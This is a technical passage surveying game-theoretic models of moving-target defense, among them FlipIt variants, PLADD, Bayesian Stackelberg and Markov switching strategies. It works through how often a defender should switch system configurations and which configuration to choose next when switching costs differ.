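A periodic schedule is a good choice only against an attacker who can't time attacks by it. Van Dijk and colleagues prove that if the attacker gets no feedback during play, a periodic schedule beats any schedule that draws its intervals at random with the same average rate. But some attackers do get feedback. Someone who has stolen a password, for example, finds out when it stops working. In one version of FlipIt, the attacker learns with each move exactly when the defender last moved. Against a periodic defender, this attacker moves immediately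 after every defensive move and has control almost all the time.

To drive out an attacker with this information, the defender must move more than 1/k₁ times per hour, twice the rate needed before. In the example with costs of 1 and 4 hours, the interval must drop from 8 hours to 4, and the defender's payoff falls from nearly seven eighths to nearly three quarters.

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamical low-rank equilibrium computation for stochastic games*, point out that most moving-target defenses switch on periodic schedules fixed in advance, and that the system becomes predictable again once an attacker learns the schedule. This predictability hurts the defender most in FlipIt, because attacks there succeed instantly. In the one-timer model, the attacker also restarts right after each switch but still needs the attack time T to succeed, so a fixed timer remains mostly effective.

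The defender in FlipIt can make the feedback useless by moving at exponentially distributed random times, because the time of the last move then doesn't help the attacker predict the next one. Van Dijk and colleagues show that the attacker's best reply is to move periodically. If the defender moves at an average rate s, the attacker's best interval δ solves e^(−sδ)(1 + sδ) = 1 − sk₁, and the attacker should give up if k₁ is 1/s or more. Here too, a player with a timer faces a memoryless opponent, so this is the one-timer condition with the roles reversed and L equal to 1.

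Randomly timed moves sometimes come close together, and the second then achieves little. Van Dijk and colleagues therefore tried a fixed wait after each move, followed by an exponentially distributed delay. In their simulations, this raised the defender's payoff by 15 to 140 percent. When the attacker's moves cost twice as much as the defender's, the payoff rose from 0.50 to 0.72. They leave open which random schedule is best.

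### Evicting the attacker and erasing what was learned

FlipIt has no configurations, and a defensive move retakes control without removing the attacker's knowledge. *Evaluating Moving Target Defense with PLADD* (2015), by Jones, Outkin and colleagues, extends FlipIt to moving-target defense with a model called PLADD ("Probabilistic Learning Attacker, Dynamic Defender"). Attacks take a random time and become faster on average after the attacker's first success. The defender has two moves, take and morph. A take evicts the attacker but leaves the attacker's knowledge intact and doesn't interrupt an attack in progress. A morph evicts the attacker, cancels any attack in progress and restores the original, longer attack times.

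Jones and colleagues aim for deterrence, arguing that no serious system owner would willingly accept an equilibrium with steady losses. They prove that if the defender makes takes periodically and often enough, a rational attacker's expected payoff falls to zero for any continuous distribution of attack times with a finite mean.

Whether the defender should morph at all depends on how much time the attacker's knowledge saves. In one example, a take costs the defender 1 and a morph costs 3, while each attack costs the attacker 1 plus 0.2 per unit of time. An experienced attacker needs 10 units on average, and an attacker starting from scratch needs 100. The defender does best by using only morphs, one every 42.7 units, for a payoff of 0.93. If an attacker starting from scratch needs only 20 units, a morph is no longer worth its higher cost, and the defender should use only takes, one every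 5.5 units, for a payoff of 0.82.

With exponential attack times, and with the defender allowed to space takes unevenly, Jones and colleagues found no case in which mixing takes and morphs did better than the better move alone. As costs changed, the best plan often jumped from no morphs to only morphs, so a small error in estimated costs could lead a defender near the boundary to choose the wrong plan. The change was more gradual when attack costs were very low, and with uniformly distributed attack times one mixed schedule was best. Jones and colleagues say that practical use needs calibration with real data.

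Another weakness of takes on a fixed timer is that an attacker can gain time in control by delaying the attack. Suppose every attack needs three quarters of the interval between takes. An attacker who starts right after each take has control for the last quarter of every interval. An attacker who first waits slightly more than a quarter of an interval succeeds just after the next take and has control for almost the whole interval that follows. Repeating this every second interval gives the attacker about twice as much time in control with half as many attacks. A morph prevents this by cancelling the attack in progress.

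### Switching on a learned signal

A defender who switches on a timer doesn't react to anything that happens between switches. Sun, Fei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Moving Target Defense Temporal Decision-Making Approach*, combined FlipIt with a Stackelberg game to let the defender react. The attacker and defender compete for control of the attack surface, the parts of the system an attacker can find and exploit.

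The defender monitors how often attacks arrive, how heavily loaded the system is and how long the attack surface has been exposed. Thresholds on these three measures determine which of four states the network is in: normal, fragile, damaged or recovering. The defender knows the thresholds, but the attacker has to discover them by trial and error. A "belief factor" records the attacker's current estimate of them. The defender estimates the attacker's beliefs and tries to switch before they become accurate. Both sides improve their strategies by reinforcement learning, trying actions and favouring those that earn higher rewards. The defender's reward combines security, performance and cost, with weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 in the main tests.

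Sun and colleagues tested the method on a simulated network of 400 hosts whose addresses the defender could change. Between 50 and 200 machines scanned the network, and every host they found joined the scan. Without moving-target defense, the scanners found nearly all the hosts within 100 to 300 seconds, but more than half stayed hidden when the defender used the method. It also needed fewer address changes than three earlier methods to keep the same share of hosts hidden.

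The tests compare whole methods that differ in several ways, so the gain may not come mainly from estimating the attacker's beliefs. The policy was also trained for one simulated network, with all three thresholds set to the same value. A defender of another system would have to choose thresholds and reward weights and retrain the policy, whereas the one-timer formula requires only m, L and the distribution of attack times.

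### Other recent versions of FlipIt

*BG-FlipIn* (Jiao, Chen and Hong, 2025) adds a third player, an insider with legitimate access who may be malicious, careless or bribed by the attacker. The defender knows only the probability of each type. The paper derives equilibrium rates that the defender can use without finding out which type is present. In its model, an insider who leaks a fraction γ of the resource reduces the value of the defender's time in control by that fraction. This affects the choice of rate in the same way as dividing the defender's move cost by 1 − γ, so a 20 percent leak is equivalent to a 25 percent higher move cost.

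Other versions address problems outside computer security. In *Flip Co-op* (2025) and *Flip-Team* (2026), a human and an autonomous agent share control of a machine and decide when one should take over from the other. In *Flip-Team*, both try to minimise the same costs, and a human takeover succeeds only with some probability. Neither game has an attacker to evict, so neither helps determine how often a defense should switch.

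*PoolFlip* (Cadet, Boboila and colleagues, 2025) builds on earlier versions of the security game that had several resources or let players inspect them. Players can check who controls a resource without taking it, usually for a smaller penalty than a move carries. Cadet and colleagues trained defenders against a growing population of attackers, because a defender trained against one opponent may fail against another. Against a type of attacker absent from training, these defenders earned an average reward of 32, compared with 14 for defenders trained by a simpler method.

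Checks that cost much less than a switch could change the one-timer schedule considerably. In the earlier example, with L at 100, a mean attack time of 10 hours and m at 50, if a check costs 5 and always detects a compromise, the defender can check regularly and switch only after finding an intruder. The best interval between checks is then about 1.1 hours, and the total cost falls from 30 to about 15 per hour. The saving depends on the attack being memoryless. If attackers build up progress over time, a defender who finds no intruder and skips the switch also leaves that progress in place.

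## Choosing the next configuration when moves differ in price

A defender with one timer needs only one switching cost, but with several configurations, each move can have its own. Redirecting a web application's traffic to a copy written in another language is quick, for example, while moving all its data to another database can take hours. Even if the timer is fixed, the defender still has to choose the next configuration. An attacker could predict that choice if the defender always made the move with the lowest switching cost.

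### A web application with four configurations

Much of the research on this question uses the web application from the 2017 study by Sengupta and colleagues. Later experiments in which the defender learns a strategy by trial and error use it too. The application has four configurations, each pairing Python or PHP with one of two common database systems, MySQL or PostgreSQL. Few organisations maintain four versions of one program, so the researchers wrote software that automatically converts the application from one language or database to the other. The team's security experts set the switching costs by hand on a scale from 0 to 10. The cost of switching between two configurations is the same in both directions, and the cost of keeping the current one is zero.

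| What changes | Move | Switching cost |
|---|---|---|
| Language | PHP to Python, keeping MySQL | 2 |
| Language | PHP to Python, keeping PostgreSQL | 2 |
| Database | MySQL to PostgreSQL, keeping Python | 5 |
| Database | MySQL to PostgreSQL, keeping PHP | 6 |
| Both | Python with MySQL to PHP with PostgreSQL | 9 |
| Both | PHP with MySQL to Python with PostgreSQL | 10 |

Changing only the language has a switching cost of 2, because the defender mainly has to send traffic to a different server. Changing the database has a switching cost of at least 5, because the defender has to convert its structure and copy its contents.

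The attacks come from the National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of known software flaws. Sengupta and colleagues took flaws from January 2013 to August 2016 and assigned them to three types of attacker according to each type's skills.

| Attacker type | Skills | Probability | Attacks available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script kiddie (a novice using ready-made tools) | PHP, MySQL | 0.15 | 34 |
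| Database hacker | MySQL, PostgreSQL | 0.35 | 269 |
| Mainstream hacker | Python, PHP, MySQL | 0.50 | 48 |

The catalogue also provides the payoffs. If an attack succeeds, the defender loses the flaw's impact score, which goes up to 10, and the attacker gains its base score, which reflects both the impact and how easy the flaw is to exploit. If an attack fails, neither side loses anything.

### Drawing every configuration from the same odds

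Sengupta and colleagues treat the application as a Bayesian Stackelberg game, a Stackelberg game in which the defender knows only how likely each type of attacker is. In every period, the defender draws configuration i with probability x_i, whatever is running at the time. Each type of attacker knows these probabilities and picks the attack with the highest expected reward. The defender chooses the probabilities that minimise

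**Σ_l P_l · Σ_i x_i · D(a_l, i) + α · Σ_i Σ_j c_ij · x_i · x_j.**

The first part is the expected damage. P_l is the probability of facing attacker type l, a_l is that type's best attack, and D(a_l, i) is the damage a_l does to configuration i, which is zero if i doesn't have the flaw that a_l exploits. The second part is the expected switching cost. Because the draws are independent, the system is in configuration i in one period and j in the next with probability x_i · x_j, and c_ij is the cost of that move.

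The weight α determines how much switching costs count. In *Moving Target Defense for Web Applications using Bayesian Stackelberg Games*, a longer version of the study, Sengupta, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016) explain that α = 0 gives the most secure strategy and α = 1 makes switching costs as important as security. They hope a bank would choose a low value.

The researchers compared the model's strategy with choosing configurations uniformly at random, as existing systems did. The model's strategy excluded both MySQL configurations and chose between PHP and Python with equal probability, always with PostgreSQL. Expected damage fell from 5 to 3.25 per period. The expected switching cost fell from 4.25 to 1 because the only remaining switch was between languages, which had a low switching cost. But since both remaining configurations run PostgreSQL, switching between them does not protect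 against an attack on the database itself.

This strategy stayed the best for every α from 0 to 1, which surprised the researchers until they noticed that the two most secure configurations also happened to have a cheap move between them. To check that the model responds to switching costs, they raised the price of that move from 2 to 10:

| Weight α | Strategy reported |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.3 | Coin toss between the two PostgreSQL configurations |
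| 0.4 to 1.2 | Uniform draw from all four |
| Above 1.2 | Python with MySQL half the time, PHP with MySQL and Python with PostgreSQL a quarter each |
| Close to 2 | Coin toss between the two MySQL configurations |

The change at 0.4 doesn't follow from the cost formula. With the higher price, the PostgreSQL coin toss costs 3.25 + 5α per period and the uniform draw costs 5 + 5.25α, so the uniform draw is worse at every α. The products x_i · x_j make the problem hard to solve, so the researchers replaced each with a variable that approximates it. This approximation seems to have produced the change. The last row is also odd if α is meant to push the defender towards the lowest switching cost, because a defender who never moves has a switching cost of zero.

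Two further tests used the original prices with α at 0.2. When the researchers varied the probabilities of the three attacker types, wrong estimates caused an average relative loss of 0.061 for the model's strategy, compared with 0.88 for the uniform draw. They also looked for the flaw most worth fixing. Repairing one that two of the three attacker types relied on cut the total cost from about 3.45 to 2.4 per period, so a defender who has the budget for either a patch or more switching should compare the two.

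### What independent draws waste

The system can spend a quarter of its time in each configuration with an average switching cost well below 4.25 per period. Suppose the defender stays put half the time and otherwise moves to the next configuration in a loop: PHP with MySQL, Python with MySQL, Python with PostgreSQL, PHP with PostgreSQL, and back to the start. The four moves have switching costs of 2, 5, 2 and 6, so the average is 1.875 per period. An attacker who knows only how often each configuration runs does no better against the loop than against independent draws.

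Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge that their strategy is no longer optimal after the first period, because it ignores which configuration is running. They suggest solving the problem again each period with the actual prices of moving from the current configuration. This uses the correct price for the next move but ignores the prices of later moves from the new configuration.

The loop becomes a problem if the attacker knows the previous configuration, because only two configurations can follow it. Liuzzi, Locatelli and colleagues (2020), in *Computing mixed strategies equilibria in presence of switching costs*, defend independent draws because knowing the present configuration then doesn't help anyone predict the next one. But the best odds are hard to compute. Liuzzi and colleagues prove the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. Leading commercial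 solvers failed to find proven optimal solutions to the paper's test problems with 50 configurations, though a specialised method did much better.

Choosing each configuration independently of the last one can waste money, even when the attacker knows the last one. Tsodikovich, Venel and Zseleva (2021), in *Repeated Games with Switching Costs*, give an example with four options in a circle. Staying put or moving one place clockwise is free, and any other move costs c. One exploit works on options 1 and 3, another works on options 2 and 4, and the defender loses 1 for each successful attack. If the defender stays or steps clockwise with equal probability, the attacker has an even chance of choosing the right exploit, so the defender loses 0.5 per period on average and pays nothing for switching. A defender who chooses independently each period must sometimes make an expensive move or else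 never switch. The average loss per period, including switching costs, is then at least 0.5 + c/4 with switching or 1 without it, whichever is smaller. When c is 1, the best independent strategy therefore loses 0.75 per period instead of 0.5.

The waste is often smaller. Tsodikovich and colleagues study zero-sum games, in which the attacker gains whatever the defender loses, including the switching costs. They prove that with two configurations and two attacks, independent draws lose nothing, because the defender's best strategy is either to use the odds that would be best without switching costs or never to switch. In an example with three hiding places and equal switching costs, taking the current place into account lowers the defender's cost by less than 2 percent. When a move costs the same in both directions, independent draws achieve at least half the possible saving, measured from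 the worst possible outcome.

They also find that the best strategy usually stays the same when all switching costs rise or fall slightly together, as long as the defender takes the current configuration into account. This helps when the costs are rough estimates, like those for the web application.

Some newer models still choose only how often each asset is in each place. In *MT2M*, Kassem, Rifà Pous and Garcia-Alfaro spread servers of different value across several network paths so that every path carries the same expected value, with as few moves as possible. They report defense costs up to 15 percent lower than with earlier methods. However, if three servers worth 3, 2 and 1 share two paths, their method would put the first on one path and the other two on the other, and then never move them. Both paths are worth 3, which satisfies the measure of expected damage, but a patient attacker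 can learn where each server is.

### Letting the next move depend on the current configuration

In *A Stackelberg Game and Markov Modeling of Moving Target Defense*, Feng, Zheng and colleagues let the odds of choosing each configuration depend on the current one, which they assume the attacker also knows. In each period, the defender stays or moves, and the attacker then picks one configuration to attack. If the guess is right, the attack succeeds and the defender loses 1. Even if the attack fails, the attacker learns by the end of the period which configuration was running. The attacker also knows the defender's strategy and so always attacks the most likely next configuration.

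Let p_j be the probability of choosing configuration j next when s is running now. The attacker succeeds with probability max p_j, the largest of these. The lowest discounted cost from s onwards is therefore

**C(s) = min over p of [ max p_j + Σ_j p_j · (c_sj + γ · C(j)) ].**

Here γ is the discount factor, which Feng and colleagues call α. The equation includes the loss from attacks, the price of the next move and the cost of continuing from the new configuration. Because C appears on both sides, the defender starts with C at zero everywhere, calculates the right-hand side, uses the results as the new values of C, and repeats until the values settle.

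Each repetition requires the best probabilities for every configuration. Feng and colleagues prove that these always have a simple form, in which the defender chooses equally among a few options and never uses the rest. The defender can find them as follows:

1. Give each reachable configuration j, including the current one, a score θ_j = c_sj + γ · C(j), which is the price of moving there plus the discounted cost of continuing from there.
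2. Rank the options from the lowest score to the highest.
3. Start with only the first option. The attacker then always guesses correctly, so the cost is 1 + θ₁.
4. Add the next option if its score is below the current cost. With k options, the cost becomes (1 + θ₁ + … + θ_k) / k.
5. Stop at the first option whose score is too high, and choose each of the k options with probability 1/k.

The test in step 4 works because the new cost is a weighted average of the old cost and the new option's score. Adding an option therefore lowers the cost only if the option's score is below the old cost.

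The equal split follows from the attacker's rule, under which only the largest probability affects the attacker's chance of success. For any limit on that probability, the defender does best to give the lowest-scoring options the full limit, in order, and the next option any remainder. As the limit moves between 1/(k + 1) and 1/k, the cost changes linearly, so it is lowest at one of the two ends, where all the options in use have equal probabilities.

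Feng and colleagues illustrate their model with a mobile app that has four working configurations. The dashes mark moves the defender can't make in one step.

| From / to | Objective-C, iOS | JavaScript, iOS | JavaScript, Android | Java, Android |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective-C, iOS | 0 | 0.8 | 1.5 | – |
| JavaScript, iOS | 0.7 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| JavaScript, Android | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Java, Android | – | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0 |

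Suppose the Objective-C version is running and the defender considers only one period, so the scores are just the prices 0, 0.8 and 1.5. Staying put gives an expected loss of 1, because the attacker is sure to guess right. The 0.8 move passes the test because 0.8 is less than 1, and splitting equally between staying and moving lowers the expected loss to (1 + 0 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.9. Of this, 0.5 comes from attacks, half of which succeed, and 0.4 comes from switching. The 1.5 move fails the test because 1.5 is more than 0.9, and including it would raise the expected loss to 1.1.

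Looking further ahead can change the defender's choice. When JavaScript on iOS is running, a defender who considers only one period chooses with equal probability among staying, moving to Android at a cost of 0.6, and moving to Objective-C at a cost of 0.7. With γ at 0.5, the defender stops moving to Objective-C. That move costs only 0.1 more than the move to Android, but later moves from Objective-C have high costs. The total discounted cost is 1.70 starting from Objective-C and 1.34 starting from JavaScript on Android.

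A move with a higher switching cost can be the better choice once later costs are counted. In a ten-configuration example, Feng and colleagues find that the defender uses a move with a cost of 0.39 and never uses one with a cost of 0.30, because the lower-cost move leads to a configuration from which later costs are much higher.

### When every move costs the same

Suppose the defender can move from any configuration to K others, each at the same price c. All configurations then have the same long-run cost C. The score for staying is γC, and the score for each move is c + γC. If staying is the only option used in this step, the cost is 1 + γC, so moving passes the test only if c is less than 1.

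If one move passes, they all do, because their scores are equal and each addition leaves the cost above that score. The defender therefore chooses each of the K + 1 options with probability 1/(K + 1). The attacker succeeds once in K + 1 periods on average, and the defender moves in the other K out of K + 1:

C = 1/(K + 1) + Kc/(K + 1) + γC

Solving for C gives

**C = (1 + Kc) / ((1 − γ)(1 + K)) if c is at most 1, and C = 1/(1 − γ) if c is more than 1.**

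If c is more than 1, the defender never moves and accepts a successful attack every period. Shifting one percentage point of probability from staying to moving lowers the attacker's chance of success by at most one percentage point. This reduces the defender's expected loss from attacks by at most 0.01, but the extra moving adds 0.01c, which is larger when c is above 1. If c is exactly 1, moving and staying give the same expected loss.

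Without discounting, the cost per period is c + (1 − c)/(1 + K). With c at 0.5, it is 0.75 with one alternative (K = 1), 0.625 with three and 0.5625 with seven. Each extra alternative helps less than the last because the attacker's chance of success is already low. The cost never falls below c because a defender with many alternatives moves almost every period.

When switching costs differ, the defender stops using the highest-cost moves first. Tsodikovich and colleagues solve a similar game with three configurations, using long-run average cost. Switching between the first and second configurations has a cost of c, between the first and third 2c, and between the second and third 3c.

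| Value of c | Best strategy |
|---|---|
| Below 1/6 | Choose equally among all three, whatever is running |
| 1/6 to 3/13 | As above, but never move from the second to the third |
| 3/13 to 1 | Choose equally between the first and second |
| Above 1 | Never move |

The odds depend on the current configuration only in the second row. With c at 0.2, that row's strategy costs about 0.587 per period, compared with 0.6 for drawing independently from either all three configurations or the cheaper two. The saving is small because the defender avoids only one expensive move.

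### Tests on larger networks and advice to defenders

Feng and colleagues also tested their method on randomly generated networks of configurations, in which each possible move was available with a fixed probability. They first used 100 networks of 50 configurations each, with moves that varied in price, and compared the equal-split rule with two simpler strategies. One chose uniformly among the available moves, and the other made moves less likely in proportion to their price. The equal-split rule had the lowest cost, and its advantage grew as switching became more expensive. Choosing uniformly sometimes beat the strategy that took prices into account, which suggests that a plausible rule of thumb for using prices can be worse than ignoring them.

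They then gave every available move the same price. In networks of 128 configurations, the cost fell sharply as the first few alternatives became available and then levelled off, as the formula predicts. Networks in which every configuration had the same number of alternatives had lower costs than random networks with the same average number. This is because having fewer alternatives than average raises a configuration's cost by more than having extra alternatives lowers it. With about eight alternatives per configuration, networks of 40, 200 and 1,000 configurations had almost the same cost.

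Feng and colleagues therefore advise defenders to allow more moves between existing configurations before adding new ones. For example, the defender's cost per period is (1 + 2c)/3 with eight configurations and two alternatives for each, but only (1 + 3c)/4 with four configurations and three alternatives for each. When c is 0.5, these costs are 0.667 and 0.625.

They also advise defenders with few alternatives to add more, and defenders with many to lower the price of switching. If c is 0.5 and the defender has one alternative, adding a second saves 0.083 per period, while cutting the price of every move by 0.1 saves 0.05. With four alternatives, adding a fifth saves 0.017, while the same price cut saves 0.08.

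This advice assumes that each attack works on only one configuration. In the web application, a flaw in MySQL can affect both configurations that use it, so adding another MySQL version would do little to stop an attacker who exploits it. Feng and colleagues also assume that all configurations are equally valuable and hard to attack. The model of Sengupta and colleagues allows for shared flaws and unequal damage, but its probabilities for choosing the next configuration don't depend on the current one. *Zero-determinant Strategy for Moving Target Defense* lets the next move depend on what both sides did in the previous period, but leaves switching costs out of its payoffs.

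### One guess in a period of fixed length

In Feng and colleagues' model, each period has a fixed length, and an attacker who guesses correctly succeeds at once. A wrong guess gains the attacker nothing until the next period, however long the current one lasts. These assumptions make it simpler to choose where to move, but they make the model unsuitable for deciding how often to move.

Suppose a switch costs 50, a compromise loses the defender 20 per hour, and the defender has three alternatives to the current configuration. With one-hour periods, a successful attack causes a loss of 20. The ratio of switching cost to attack loss, c, is then 2.5, so the defender should never move and loses the full 20 per hour. With six-hour periods, a successful attack causes a loss of 120, and c falls to about 0.42. The defender should then choose equally among all four configurations, for a total loss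 of 11.25 per hour, including switching costs. Whether c is above or below the threshold of 1 therefore depends on the length of the period as well as on the switching cost.

Even longer periods would also look better in this model, because the cost of switching in this example is 5 + 37.5/T per hour for a period of T hours, which falls as T grows. The attacker gets only one guess per period, so a defender who switches once a year faces one guess a year. A real attacker who guessed wrong would try again, and one who guessed right would still need time to break in. Li and colleagues replace the instant guess with a random attack time and let the defender choose the length of each period. They then compare the resulting Markov strategy with independent draws.

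## Choosing the interval and the next configuration together

The cost of moving affects both how long each interval should last and which configuration should come next. Suppose a system has two equally strong configurations, a compromise costs 100 per hour, and a memoryless attack takes 10 hours on average. At the end of each interval, the defender can restore the running configuration to a clean state for 20, or pay more to move to the other one. The attacker knows which configuration ran last and gets one guess per interval. If a move costs 80, the best plan is to restore the same configuration every 2.1 hours, for a total cost of 19.3 per hour. If a move costs 60, the best plan is to choose between restoring and moving with equal probability every 4.7 hours, for a total cost of 18.6 per hour.

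A defender who settled the interval first would miss the coin-toss plan, because with only 2.1 hours between switches, the attacker has control too briefly for confusing them to be worth the extra 40. Li and Zheng's 2019 model chooses the interval and the next configuration together, and Li and colleagues extended it in 2020.

### A row of probabilities and an interval for each configuration

The defender's strategy has two parts for every configuration i:

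- **a row of probabilities** p_i1, …, p_in, where p_ij is the chance that configuration j comes after i
- **an interval** τ_i, which is how long the next configuration will stay up.

The interval depends on the configuration the system is leaving, not on the one it draws next. A strong configuration and a weak one therefore get the same interval if the system switches to them from the same configuration. By the square-root rule, a configuration that takes four times as long to break should stay up about twice as long, so this restriction can waste money. Li and Zheng accept it to simplify the problem and leave intervals that depend on the next configuration to future work.

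The attacker notices each switch immediately and bets on one configuration. Breaking configuration j takes a random time a_j. If the bet is right, the attacker can expect to have control for

**w_ij = E[max(τ_i − a_j, 0)]**

hours before the next switch. If it is wrong, the attacker gets nothing until then. The best bet is the configuration with the largest p_ij · w_ij. With losses measured in hours of attacker control, the defender's expected cost for the interval is

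**c(i) = max_j (p_ij · w_ij) + Σ_j p_ij · m_ij,**

where m_ij is the price of going from i to j, and m_ii is the price of restoring i. The defender wants the lowest long-run average cost.

### Turning unequal intervals into equal steps

Standard methods for Markov decision processes assume that every step takes the same time, so both papers convert the problem using Schweitzer's method. They divide each cost by its interval to get c(i)/τ_i, then divide time into steps of length h, which must be shorter than the shortest interval. (The papers call this length γ, the letter used earlier for the discount factor.) In each step, the system moves from i to a different configuration j with probability h · p_ij / τ_i, and otherwise stays at i.

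The earlier example shows why this works. A one-hour stay costs 6 and a four-hour stay costs 9, or 6 and 2.25 per hour. With h set to half an hour, the converted system leaves the first configuration with probability 0.5 per step and the second with probability 0.125, so it spends a fifth of its steps in the first and four fifths in the second. Its average cost is 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 2.25 = 3 per hour. This matches the original system's total cost of 15 over 5 hours, because the conversion gives stays steps in proportion to their length.

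Li and Zheng then solve the converted problem by value iteration:

1. Give every configuration a value V(i) of zero.
2. For each configuration i, try every interval τ on a grid, such as 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on.
3. For each τ, find the probabilities that minimise [max_j (p_j · w_j) + Σ_j p_j · (m_ij + h · V(j))] / τ + (1 − h/τ) · V(i).
4. Keep the interval and probabilities with the lowest result, which becomes the new V(i).
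5. Repeat from step 2 until every V(i) rises by nearly the same amount in each round. That amount is the long-run cost per hour.

The method uses the grid because the interval and the probabilities are hard to optimise together. Once τ is fixed, the best probabilities have a simple form. Each option j has a score θ_j = m_ij + h · V(j), which combines the penalty for moving to j with the value of being there. The defender uses only the options with low scores and gives each a probability proportional to 1/w_j, so that the attacker expects the same gain from betting on any of them.

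For example, suppose the defender switches between two configurations every 10 hours, and their attack times are memoryless with means of 5 and 20 hours. An attacker who guesses the configuration correctly gets an average of 5.7 hours of control over the weak one or 2.1 hours over the strong one. The defender should choose the weak one 27 percent of the time and the strong one 73 percent. Either guess then yields about 1.5 hours on average. The attacker's best guess would yield 2.8 hours if the defender chose both equally often and 2.1 if the defender always used the strong one.

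This generalises the equal split that Feng and colleagues found for configurations that are equally hard to break. Their test for adding options also applies, but the current cost is now (1 + Σ θ_j/w_j) / Σ (1/w_j), where both sums are over the options in use.

### Several types of attacker and no forced moves

In the 2019 model, the defender must give every move at least a small probability. The system can then get from any configuration to any other, so the long-run cost doesn't depend on where it starts. Li and Zheng argue that the loss from this restriction is negligible if the minimum is small enough, and that a real defender would be unlikely to leave configurations unused anyway, because doing so makes it easier for the attacker to guess the current one.

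The minimum probability isn't always negligible. They set it at 0.01 in their simulations, some of which had 30 configurations. With 30, the defender can never choose any one configuration more than 71 percent of the time, however good it is. In the later experiments of Li and colleagues, which have no minimum, the best strategies permanently stop using some configurations.

Removing the minimum required a new convergence proof. Li and colleagues assume only that the defender may choose any probabilities, so some strategy leads from each configuration to every other. If getting from i to j takes T_ij steps on average and no step costs more than β, then V(i) can exceed V(j) by at most β · T_ij. In each round, the algorithm multiplies the old values by a factor that rises from one half towards 1. Using this bound and the rising factor, they prove that the algorithm reaches a strategy as close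 to the best as the defender wants, apart from the error due to the grid of intervals.

The 2020 model also has several types of attacker, as in the Bayesian Stackelberg game. An attacker picks an attack method instead of a configuration, and one method can work on several configurations. If the method doesn't work on the running configuration, the model sets the attack time to infinity. Each method has one number for the attacker's gain per unit of time and another for the defender's loss.

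The simple rule for the probabilities no longer applies, because changing them can change which attack each type of attacker prefers. Li and colleagues instead solve a mixed-integer quadratic program, in which some variables must be 0 or 1. Here, one such variable per attack records whether the given type of attacker uses it. The web application has 351 attacks, four configurations and 26 possible intervals, so each round of value iteration requires solving 104 of these programs. Li and colleagues note in the published version that the algorithm can be slow. It converges much faster if the defender always keeps some small probability of moving to one particular configuration, and they conjecture that this only slightly worsens the defender's results.

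### Simulations with 5 to 30 configurations

Li and Zheng compared their method with two simpler rules on randomly generated systems. One rule chose every configuration with equal probability. The other used probabilities that made every bet equally good for the attacker but did not depend on which configuration was running. Each rule used the best single interval for the whole system. Attack times were exponential, intervals could range from 0.1 to 5, and each result averaged 100 trials.

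In the first test, switching costs ranged from 0 to 1.5 and mean attack times from 1 to 2. As the number of configurations rose from 5 to 30, overall costs fell under all three strategies, but much faster under the Markov strategy. This is partly because the researchers drew each switching cost independently, so the lowest of n switching costs averages 1.5/(n + 1), which is 0.25 with 5 configurations and about 0.05 with 30. The Markov strategy can favor these low-cost switches, while the equal-probability rule averages about 0.75 per switch regardless of the number of configurations. Adding configurations to a real system may not lower switching costs in this way, since a new database may be costly to switch to from every existing configuration.

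Two further tests used ten configurations. The Markov strategy's lead grew as attacks became slower, because switching then made up more of the total cost and the simpler rules handle switching costs poorly. When all moves had similar switching costs, the rule that equalised the attacker's bets did almost as well as the Markov strategy, so a defender in that position gains little from the more complicated method. The rule fell behind as the costs became more varied.

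### The web application at a fixed interval

Li and colleagues ran their main experiments on the web application with four configurations. They compared the Markov strategy with a uniform draw and with the Bayesian Stackelberg strategy of Sengupta and colleagues, which chooses each configuration independently of the last. Li and colleagues added 2 to every switching cost to cover updating the system, so the cost is 2 for keeping the same configuration and between 4 and 12 for moving to another. Switching between the two PostgreSQL configurations, which are the most secure, has a cost of 12. This matches the variant in which Sengupta and colleagues raised the cost of that switch from 2 to 10, with the extra 2 added. As before, a weight α multiplies all the costs.

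In the first experiment, every interval lasted one unit of time and a correct attack succeeded at once. For α up to 0.3, the Markov strategy was almost the same as the Bayesian Stackelberg strategy, which chose between the two PostgreSQL configurations with equal probability. From 0.4 to 1.6, it moved to PHP with PostgreSQL and stayed there. At higher weights, it also avoided the switch out of PHP with MySQL that had the highest cost. Instead of switching directly to Python with PostgreSQL at a cost of 12, it went through Python with MySQL at a total cost of 4 + 7 = 11. The Markov strategy's cost was well below that of both alternatives, and Li and colleagues attribute this to its ability to respond to the current configuration.

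A defender who draws independently can get most of that advantage by choosing PHP with PostgreSQL every time, which has exactly the same long-run cost as settling there. Li and colleagues object that choosing one configuration with certainty leaves the attacker nothing to guess, but so does settling in one, since their attacker always learns which configuration ran last.

The Bayesian Stackelberg baseline missed this option because it relies on an approximate cost formula, which also seemed to produce odd results in the original study. Between 0.4 and 1.5, it spread its choices over three or four configurations and made many high-cost moves. Li and colleagues noticed the approximation in a separate test, where they varied the updating cost from 0 to 6 and the baseline's cost didn't change. The gap between the two methods therefore mainly measures the baseline's error. The experiment does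 show that at these switching costs the defender should soon stop moving.

### When the defender can also choose the interval

In the second experiment, attacks took time and the defender could choose any interval from 0.1 to 2.6, in steps of 0.1. As in the original study, each flaw's impact score set the defender's loss, but the loss was now per unit of time. Li and colleagues also used each flaw's exploitability score, which goes up to 10, as the rate of attack, so a flaw with a score of 5 takes 0.2 units of time to exploit on average.

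All three methods performed better than they had with a fixed interval. The Markov strategy improved least, and Li and colleagues explain that it could already adjust how often it moved by changing the probability of staying put. The best intervals were short when α was close to zero and lengthened as it rose. Once α reached about 0.3, the best interval was 2.6, the longest allowed, for every method and configuration. The tests went up to α = 2.5, so switching as rarely as possible was best in the model over almost nine tenths of the range. From α = 0.9 upwards, the Markov strategy also stopped changing configuration, and the defender only updated Python with PostgreSQL every 2.6 units.

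The one-timer condition predicts this, since it requires a switch to cost less than the loss rate times the mean attack time. For a flaw that scores 10 on both impact and exploitability, that product is 10 × 0.1 = 1. The defender's lowest-cost move, updating the running configuration, costs 2α, so it is worthwhile only if α is below 0.5. If the impact score is 6, the limit falls to 0.3. For a move that costs 12α, the limits are about 0.08 for the first flaw and 0.05 for the second. These are rough figures for single flaws, but they are close to where the change occurs.

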